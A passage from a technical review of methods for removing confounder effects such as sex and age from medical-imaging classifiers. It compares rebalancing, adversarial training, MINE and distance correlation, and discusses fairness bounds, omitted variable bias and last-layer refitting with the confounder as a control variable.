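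The 2024 results fit this explanation. On validation data with the same bias as the training data, the AUC was 98.5% for the baseline, 98.3% for distance correlation and 93.8% for MINE. Apparently, the distance-correlation network still relied on the shortcut, while the MINE network relied on it much less.

MINE's success is still surprising, because penalising mutual information also conflicts with accuracy when label and confounder are related. Funke and colleagues prove that two independent parts cannot both keep all the information about two related attributes. They illustrate this with a linear model that estimates two attributes from noisy measurements, with a correlation of 0.8 between the attributes in training and none in one of the tests.

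| Training objective | Variance explained, training | Variance explained, uncorrelated test |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Zero mutual information | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Zero conditional mutual information | 90.9% | 90.9% |

MINE probably avoided a loss of this size because it was still far from achieving independence on the training data. A probe on *z*₁ identified effusions 80% of the time on balanced X-rays. Effusion and sex agree in 95% of the training data, so features that detect effusions this well must also be related to sex there.

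The last row of the table uses the conditional version, which penalises dependence only among samples with the same value of an attribute. Funke and colleagues also tried it on photographs of celebrities in which most men were smiling and most women were not. An ordinary network failed to recognise the rare non-smiling men 49% of the time, and the conditional penalty reduced this to 25%. The benchmark did not include a conditional penalty, so its results for distance correlation alone are weak evidence about methods such as DISCO.

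### Weaker associations and computing time

An association of 95% is unusually strong, but Müller and Berens defend it by pointing to a well-known collection of COVID-19 X-rays in which almost all the positive cases came from a single source.

The researchers also repeated the experiment with associations from 70% to 98%. On the digits, no method improved much on the baseline up to 85%, but at 98% the best methods gained 25 to 30 points on inverted data. On the retinal scans, gains appeared at 90–93% and reached 40 to 50 points at 98%. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70–85%, probably because effusions are harder to detect than drusen or digit shapes, which makes a network more likely to rely on sex instead. The adversarial network became less effective on X-rays above 90% unless they combined it with rebalancing.

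Training times until convergence differed far more than accuracy:

| Minutes | Digits | X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Rebalancing | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Adversarial | 10 | 19 | 11 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| MINE | 501 | 52 | 76 |
| MINE + rebalancing | 103 | 23 | 63 |

MINE is slow because it needs extra updates to *T*. Distance correlation with rebalancing gave similar accuracy and similarly clean features in much less time, so it is more practical when there are enough exceptions to resample.

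### Rebalancing as a competitor

Rebalancing has also done well outside medical imaging. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared it with more complicated methods on two image datasets and two text datasets. Accuracy in the worst group, averaged over the datasets, was 73.5% with no correction, 78.4% when rare groups were drawn more often, 78.8% when examples were discarded until all groups were the same size, and 80.5% with group DRO. Most of group DRO's lead came from one text dataset.

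Discarding images until all groups were the same size raised worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds photographs from 85.5% to 89.1%, even though the smallest group had 56 images and only 224 of 4,795 remained in total. The network's earlier training on everyday photographs probably helped. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying this method first, because training is faster and remains stable in long runs. Sampling images from rare groups more often requires stopping training early, since a network that sees the same few images repeatedly can memorise them.

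Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, reach a similar conclusion for text, including clinical notes from different sources. Their toolkit contains 19 methods, and they found that removing the association from the training data was still a strong baseline.

These comparisons may overstate the benefit of rebalancing as a training method. Idrissi and colleagues found that knowing the groups matters more for choosing between trained models than for training them. In the 2024 study, Müller and colleagues rebalanced the data before setting aside the validation images, so they chose the rebalanced networks on balanced data and the others on biased data. If the 2026 benchmark did the same, part of the benefit of rebalancing may come from better model selection.

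Even model selection becomes unreliable when very few images go against the association between confounder and label. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested correction methods on small image datasets with extremely strong associations, and kept the same associations in the validation data. They found that the rare groups were then too small to guide the choice of settings. They also note that many methods require a group label for each image, and that assigning these labels by hand is often infeasible.

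Schrouff and colleagues show that rebalancing can fail even with plenty of data. With a single coloured strip on the digits, rebalancing raised worst-group accuracy from 38% to 84%. When they added a green cross whose position was also related to the digit, but balanced only the strip, worst-group accuracy was 56%. When the strip's colour depended on both the digit and the confounder, worst-group accuracy was close to zero.

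Adding a penalty to rebalancing can help or harm. Schrouff and colleagues penalised differences, measured by MMD, between the predictions for confounder groups with the same label, which is a sound use of MMD. The penalty markedly improved worst-group accuracy when colour depended on both variables. In the experiment with the cross, it reduced worst-group accuracy to chance, probably because the network came to rely on the cross alone.

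Rebalancing can also create an association. In another of their experiments, the label was whether readers found a product review helpful, which depends on the text. The confounder was an artificial change to common words, and it was originally unrelated to the text's content. Selecting reviews to balance the label and the confounder made the content related to the confounder, so a penalty on marginal dependence then removed useful information.

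### Several confounders and other gaps

Müller and Berens removed one known confounder at a time, and they warn that a network may switch to another shortcut once the first is gone. Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025), in *MIMM-X*, tested two confounders at once. Their method reserves one part of the features for the label and one for each confounder, and uses a single MINE network to estimate the dependence between the label part and all the confounder parts together.

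In one experiment, the network classified people as younger or older from brain scans, with sex and scan source as confounders. In another, it detected pleural effusion, with sex and age as confounders. Each confounder matched the label in 90% of the training images. The table gives accuracy.

| | Brain scans, inverted | Brain scans, balanced | X-rays, inverted | X-rays, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
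| No penalty | 27.2% | 70.2% | 42.6% | 64.0% |
| Distance correlation | 41.7% | 73.4% | 42.2% | 69.0% |
| Rebalancing | 81.9% | 87.3% | 70.3% | 76.4% |
| MIMM-X | 82.8% | 82.6% | 70.4% | 76.5% |

Rebalancing again matched the more complicated method, MIMM-X, and was nearly five points better on balanced brain scans. It also left the confounders about as hard to read from the label part as MIMM-X did. Fay and colleagues object that rebalancing enlarged the brain-scan training set by 224%, but rebalanced networks in the benchmark converged about as fast as the baseline or faster, so a larger set need not mean longer training. MIMM-X depended heavily on an extra rule that adjusts the weight of each loss during training. Without this rule and a second module that weights the confounders, its accuracy on the brain scans was close to chance.

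The benchmark's very small feature vectors are another limitation. In several networks, the two numbers for the label collapsed onto a line, so only one of them carried information. One number is enough for a yes-or-no diagnosis, but Müller and Berens note that larger feature vectors could capture more complex patterns, and these might also be harder to clear of confounder effects.

All three confounders had only two values. Rebalancing a continuous confounder such as age would require dividing it into bins, with fewer exceptions in each. Distance correlation and MINE need no bins, but the benchmark did not test them on continuous confounders.

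The comparison also left out metadata normalisation. The X-rays would have been a hard test for it, because when sex and disease are 95% associated, a batch of 50 contains only two or three exceptions that can be used to separate their effects.

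## Whether independence from the confounder is the right aim

Müller and Berens counted removal as successful when a probe could no longer predict the confounder from the features. But if a disease really is more common in one group, predictions that are independent of group must be wrong for some people. A confounder can also distort predictions that are fully independent of it.

### The base-rate bound

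Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a classifier's predictions are marginally independent of group, its error rates in two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the positive label, such as a disease.

Suppose 60% of older people and 20% of younger people are ill. Independence requires the classifier to call the same share of each group ill. If that share is 20%, the classifier misses at least 40 of every 100 older people, because 60 are ill and it calls only 20 ill. It can still be right about every younger person. If the share is 60%, at least 40 of every 100 younger people get a false alarm. If it is 40%, at least 20 of every 100 people in each group get a wrong diagnosis. For any share *q*, the error rate is at least |60% − *q*| for older people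 and |*q* − 20%| for younger people, so the two rates always add up to at least 40%.

In the example of 1,000 scans, where the groups are equally large, the bound gives the maximum accuracy of 55% calculated earlier.

The overall error can be much lower when the groups differ in size. If only a tenth of patients were older, a classifier could label 20% of each group as ill and misdiagnose 4% of all patients. All of these errors would be among older patients, 40% of whom would be misdiagnosed.

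Partial independence weakens the bound. If the classifier is allowed to classify 50% of older people and 30% of younger people as ill, the 20-point difference lowers the minimum sum of the error rates from 40% to 20%.

Zhao and Gordon also trained an adversarial network on the Adult census data to predict whether people earned at least $50,000 a year. In that data, 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women did. They trained the adversary to predict gender from the features.

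| Weight of the adversary | Overall error | Sum of errors, men and women | Difference in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

A weight of 5 removed most of the difference between men and women and raised the overall error by only 0.9 points. Raising the weight to 50 removed another 0.4 points of the difference but added 3.5 points of error.

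The bound does not explain these losses, because the base rates differ by 19.7 points and the uncorrected network's error rates already added up to more than that. The bound rules out a highly accurate classifier, but it is little help in estimating how much performance a less accurate one loses when independence is imposed.

### Why conditional independence escapes the bound

Conditional independence requires equal error rates among people with the same true label, not equal shares of positive predictions. Let *t* be the share of ill people whom the classifier labels ill, and *f* the share of healthy people whom it labels ill. Suppose 60% of the older group and 20% of the younger group are ill, and *t* and *f* are the same in both groups. The classifier then labels 0.6*t* + 0.4*f* of the older group ill and 0.2*t* + 0.8*f* of the younger group. The difference is 0.4(*t* − *f*), which is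 40 points for a perfect diagnosis (*t* = 1 and *f* = 0). Subtracting those 40 points from the base-rate difference leaves a lower bound of zero on the error.

Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) prove this in general in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*. A bound of zero permits an accurate classifier but does not guarantee one, so they train the network to lower the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. This sum is an upper limit on the error in each group when the features are conditionally independent. On balanced data, their method had a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than earlier ones. On an imbalanced dataset, it was the only method to equalise the groups' error rates, but it lost accuracy.

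### Shortcut learning as omitted variable bias

Pfeuffer and colleagues argue that the aim should be to estimate what the image contributes to the outcome once the confounder is accounted for. They write *X* for the image, *Z* for the confounder and *Y* for the outcome, and assume that the two contributions simply add up:

E[*Y* | *X*, *Z*] = β₀ + *f*_X(*X*) + *f*_Z(*Z*).

The functions *f*_X and *f*_Z are the direct effects of the image and the confounder. The direct effect of the image has two parts:

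- The mediated effect, E[*f*_X(*X*) | *Z*], is the part that one could predict from the confounder alone.
- The residual effect, *f*_X(*X*) − E[*f*_X(*X*) | *Z*], is the rest.

Suppose brains shrink with age and shrinkage raises the risk of dementia. The direct effect of the scan then includes the risk from all the shrinkage. The mediated effect is the risk from the shrinkage that is normal for a person's age, and the residual effect is the risk from any shrinkage beyond that. Here the mediated path runs from age through the brain to dementia, whereas in the HIV example the mediator lay between the disease and the scan.

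Omitted variable bias is the error that arises when a regression leaves out a variable that affects the outcome and is correlated with the variables it includes. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that a network trained on images alone has the same problem. With enough data, it learns

*f*_X(*X*) + E[*f*_Z(*Z*) | *X*],

where the second term is the bias. It is the part of the confounder's own effect that the network can infer from the image. For example, if men are more likely to misuse alcohol for social reasons, the network will give a higher risk to anyone whose brain looks male.

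### A worked example

Let the outcome be *X* + 2*Z*, where *X* is a single measurement from the image. *X* and *Z* are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The true direct effect of the image is *X*. The best estimate of *X* from *Z* is 0.5*Z*, so the mediated effect is 0.5*Z* and the residual effect is *X* − 0.5*Z*.

| Method | What it learns |
|---|---|
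| Train without *Z* | 2*X* |
| Train without *Z*, then regress *Z* out | 2(*X* − 0.5*Z*) |
| Train against a perfect adversary | A constant |
| Include *Z* in the regression | *X* + 2*Z* |

A network that is not given *Z* estimates it as 0.5*X*, so it learns *X* + 2 × 0.5*X* = 2*X*, which is twice the true effect.

Regressing *Z* out of 2*X* leaves 2*X* − *Z*, or 2(*X* − 0.5*Z*). This is independent of *Z*, so no probe could detect the confounder in it, but it is twice the true residual effect. If two people have the same *Z* and their *X* differs by 1, their outcomes also differ by 1, but their predictions differ by 2.

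With one measurement, the error only changes the scale of the prediction. But suppose the image also contains a measurement *W*, unrelated to *X* and *Z*, and the outcome is *X* + *W* + 2*Z*. After residualisation, the prediction is 2(*X* − 0.5*Z*) + *W*. This gives *X* twice as much weight as *W*, although they have equal weight in the outcome, so the prediction can rank patients in the wrong order.

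An adversarially trained network has to predict from *X* alone. When *Z* rises, the whole distribution of *X* shifts upwards, so the distribution of every non-constant function of *X* depends on *Z*. The network can therefore defeat a perfect adversary only by making the same prediction for everyone, even though *X* has a real effect.

Conditional independence does not help here either, because the true effect of the image violates it. Among people with the same outcome, *X* equals that outcome minus 2*Z*, so *X* is always lower when *Z* is higher. Conditional independence suits the situation DISCO assumes, in which the disease changes the image and the confounder has no further link to the label, but not an outcome that depends on both the image and the confounder.

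### What residualisation and adversarial training estimate

Pfeuffer and colleagues prove general versions of these results. If predictions from any method are uncorrelated with every function of the confounder, they are at least as close to the residual effect as to the direct effect. Removing the correlation therefore removes the mediated effect. This may be desirable for fairness, but in the dementia example it would discard a real cause of the disease.

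They also prove that the two common methods do not generally recover even the residual effect. Residualising after training leaves some of the omitted variable bias, as in the worked example. Adversarial training avoids this bias because the network cannot use the confounder to predict the outcome. But it finds only the closest approximation to the residual effect that can be computed from the image alone, which is exact only if the mediated effect can also be computed from the image.

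Both methods recover the residual effect if the image shows the confounder exactly, as it does when a doctor has drawn a mark beside a suspicious skin lesion, but a brain scan shows age and sex only partly.

These proofs concern independence across the whole sample, which is the goal of BR-Net. They do not directly cover CF-Net or metadata normalisation, which both take the label into account.

### Refitting the last layer with the confounder included

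In classical statistics, the remedy for omitted variable bias is to add the missing variable to the regression as a control variable. In the worked example, a regression on both *X* and *Z* gives the correct coefficients, 1 and 2. Pfeuffer and colleagues apply this to the last layer of a network, which is itself a regression on the features:

1. Divide the training data into two halves, and train a network on the first half to predict the outcome from the images.
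2. Freeze the network's earlier layers and compute the features for the second half.
3. On the second half, fit a new last layer that uses the features and the confounder together. A ridge penalty keeps the coefficients small, because there may be thousands of features.
4. Swap the halves, repeat the procedure and average the two models.

The last step is called cross-fitting, and it also works with three or more parts. The regression has to use different people from those the network was trained on, because the network's features partly fit chance variation in the training outcomes, which would bias a regression on the same people.

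One could instead train the whole network and estimate the confounder's effect at the same time. But a large network can learn to reproduce that effect from the training images, and the data then do not determine how much of the prediction to attribute to the image.

The method predicts a new patient's outcome by computing a prediction for each confounder value in the training data and averaging the results, so it does not need the patient's own age. A researcher who wants the residual effect can regress the confounder out of the estimated image effect, which works because the bias is already gone.

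Pfeuffer and colleagues tested the method on simulated images made of stripes. Some stripes were related to the confounder but had no effect on the outcome, some were related to both, and one affected the outcome but was unrelated to the confounder. They trained each model 50 times on up to 25,600 images.

Without the control variable, the error in the estimated image effect stopped falling as the training set grew, and it was larger when the confounder had a stronger effect. With the control variable, the error kept falling at about the same rate regardless of how strong the confounder's effect was. Training everything together by gradient descent gave larger errors at every sample size. The method could control for many continuous confounders at once, but it needed more data for each one added.

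The regression also has to assume the right shape for the confounder's effect. When the true effect was a wave and the regression assumed a straight line, the bias in the image effect grew with more data, because the network became better at inferring the confounder from the image. Replacing the straight line with a flexible curve solved this.

### Alcohol consumption in UK Biobank scans

The test on real data used brain scans from UK Biobank to predict high alcohol consumption. Pfeuffer and colleagues resampled the training data so that age was strongly associated with drinking, then tested the networks on a sample without that strong association. The table shows the AUC on this test set after training on age-balanced and on confounded data. The baseline's AUC fell from 0.702 to 0.614, and the last column shows how much of that drop each method recovered.

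| Method | Balanced training | Confounded training | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.702 | 0.614 | – |
| Control variable, cross-fitting with three parts | 0.710 | 0.686 | 82% |
| Control variable, cross-fitting with two parts | 0.701 | 0.685 | 81% |
| Control variable, one split | 0.677 | 0.666 | 59% |
| Control variable, no split | 0.691 | 0.635 | 24% |
| Last layer refitted on balanced groups | 0.645 | 0.672 | 66% |
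| LEACE | 0.693 | 0.642 | 32% |
| Age regressed out of features, last layer refitted | 0.694 | 0.624 | 11% |
| Age regressed out of predictions | 0.702 | 0.614 | 0% |
| Age as an extra input to the network | 0.708 | 0.612 | None |

Separate data were essential, since without a split the control variable recovered only 24% of the loss. The recovery also depends on averaging the predictions over age. When the three-part model used each person's actual age, its AUC was 0.560, lower than with no correction, because it added an age effect that did not exist in the test set.

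The same averaging puts the two regression methods at a disadvantage. It exactly undoes the correction to the predictions, which is why regressing age out of the predictions recovered nothing. With people's actual ages, that method had an AUC of 0.631, and regressing age out of the features had an AUC of 0.638. Both are still far below the control-variable method's AUC.

Deep feature reweighting, which refits the last layer on balanced groups, is a stronger competitor. It trains the network on half the data, then refits the last layer on subsets of the other half in which all combinations of age group and outcome are equally common. The fairest comparison is with the control variable after one split, since both then use a single network trained on half the data. Their AUCs were 0.672 and 0.666, a difference well within the variation between test folds. Much of cross-fitting's lead therefore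 seems to come from averaging several networks. A control variable still has the practical advantage of not requiring age to be divided into groups, which becomes infeasible with several continuous confounders.

The signal was also unusually easy to detect. The researchers treated sex as the real signal and age as the confounder, and resampled the data so that sex was strongly related to drinking. I calculate from their formula that a network that identified sex perfectly but detected nothing else would have an AUC of about 0.73. The test therefore shows that the method can preserve a strong signal, but not that it can recover subtle signs of disease.

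### Where the control-variable method fails

The method assumes that the effects of the image and the confounder are additive. This would be wrong if, for example, the same amount of brain shrinkage meant a high risk of dementia at 50 and a low risk at 85. A single image effect for all ages would then overstate the risk for older people and understate it for younger ones. Pfeuffer and colleagues leave such interactions to future work.

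The confounder also has to be measured accurately. In the simulations, adding noise to the recorded confounder left a bias that did not shrink with more data. When the recorded values were pure noise, the method did no better than a network without a control variable.

When the image encodes the confounder perfectly, the residual effect can still be estimated but the direct effect cannot. In the worked example, if *Z* were always equal to *X*, the outcome could be written as *X* + 2*Z*, 3*X* or 3*Z*, and no amount of data could show which was right. A strong but imperfect relationship amplifies errors. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that the mean squared error in the image effect is at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times the model's squared prediction error, excluding noise that no model could predict. Here ρ is the maximal correlation used in Rényi fair inference. The factor is 1.3 for a maximal correlation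 of 0.5, 5.3 for 0.9 and about 50 for 0.99. This amplification matters when the confounder is sex, which networks can identify almost perfectly from many kinds of scan.

### When removing group information can improve accuracy

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, ask when removing a protected variable from the features can improve predictions. They call removal effective if an ordinary network would have encoded the variable and the corrected one does not. They call it harmless if the corrected features keep all the information in the image that helps predict the label in the test data.

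Removing group information from a network's features provably cannot be both effective and harmless when the training and test data have the same distribution. An ideally trained network encodes group information only if it helps to predict the label, so removal can be effective only if that information is useful in the training data. Removal is harmless only if the information is useless in the test data, which cannot also be true if the two distributions are the same.

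The assumption about ideal training is doubtful, since Glocker and colleagues found that even networks with random weights encode race. But the practical conclusion does not depend on that assumption. If the test data resemble the training data, discarding useful information cannot improve the best achievable accuracy. Discarding it might still help when training data are scarce, by preventing the network from learning chance patterns.

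Jones and colleagues then tested an adversarial method on X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images, with 11 combinations of dataset and protected variable. They trained 660 networks, including some that used a version of the method that conditions on the label. When the training and test data had the same distribution, the adversary never clearly improved accuracy for either group and often reduced it.

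They also created three kinds of bias in the training data, each affecting half the ill people in one group, and tested the networks on unaltered data:

- **Presentation:** they blurred the images, so that the disease looked different in that group.
- **Prevalence:** they removed the people, so that the disease seemed rarer in that group.
- **Annotation:** they labelled the people as healthy.

Adversarial training helped the affected group only when the images were blurred and the protected variable was easy to detect. It did little against the other two biases. When the protected variable was hard to detect, it substantially reduced accuracy for both groups, probably because the adversary also removed signs of the disease. The version that conditions on the label showed the same trends.

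This seems to conflict with Müller and Berens' benchmark, where adversarial training helped on inverted X-rays even though the bias was a difference in prevalence. The benchmark's stronger bias probably explains the different result. Removing half the ill people from a group in which 40% are ill lowers the rate to 25%, whereas the benchmark used rates of about 95% and 5%. An ordinary network may rely so little on a weak association that removing it does more harm than good.

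### Fairness and new hospitals as reasons to accept the loss

One reply is that accuracy on the original data is the wrong standard. If doctors have underdiagnosed a disease in women, a network that reproduces their mistakes will score well against their labels, and a fairer network will appear less accurate. Equal treatment may also justify a real loss of accuracy. But Jones and colleagues warn of "levelling down", in which a method makes groups equal by making predictions worse for some or all of them. If 60% of one group and 20% of another are ill, a network that calls 40% of each group ill can have an error rate of 20% in both, even when a perfect diagnosis is possible.

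The loss in performance can also be small. Yang and colleagues found that an uncorrected chest X-ray network for detecting an enlarged heart had a 20-point gap in missed diagnoses between patients aged 18–40 and 80–100. Adversarial training and group DRO could close this gap with almost no loss of AUC.

However, the fairer networks were worse in other ways. For the "no finding" task, networks with smaller gaps in error rates between age groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration (the correlation was −0.85). Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, so a prediction of 70% could correspond to a different actual probability for a young patient than for an old one.

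The other reply is that a shortcut may stop working at a new hospital, so removing it can help there. Yang and colleagues found that networks whose features encoded less demographic information were often the fairest on X-rays from other hospitals. But fairness at the original hospital did not reliably predict fairness elsewhere. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and demographic variable, networks that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere. The results support preferring networks that encode less demographic information, but they do not show that complete independence is best.

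A network can also transfer better without being independent of the confounder. CORE, the method in *Learning Beyond Site Bias for OOD Generalization in Brain Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), regresses age, sex and head movement out of measurements of connection strength between brain regions. Like metadata normalisation, it includes the diagnosis in the regression, but it fits a separate regression for each hospital because age may affect the measurements differently on different scanners.

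Suppose a connection weakens by 0.03 per decade of age at one hospital, but a regression on all hospitals together estimates 0.01. If the patients at that hospital are a decade older than the controls, the shared correction leaves a false difference of 0.02 between the two groups. Fitting a separate regression for each hospital removes this difference. For a new hospital, CORE uses a weighted average of the existing corrections, giving more weight to those that agree with the others. This reduces the error but does not eliminate it.

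Wang and colleagues tested CORE on four collections of functional MRI scans, each time leaving out one hospital and predicting autism, depression or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder there. Its average accuracy was 1.8 to 6.0 points higher than the best competitor's, but the standard deviation across hospitals was 5 to 11 points, and CORE also modelled the brain's connections differently from its competitors. Replacing the separate regressions with a shared one was a more direct test, and it lowered performance on both collections where they tried it.
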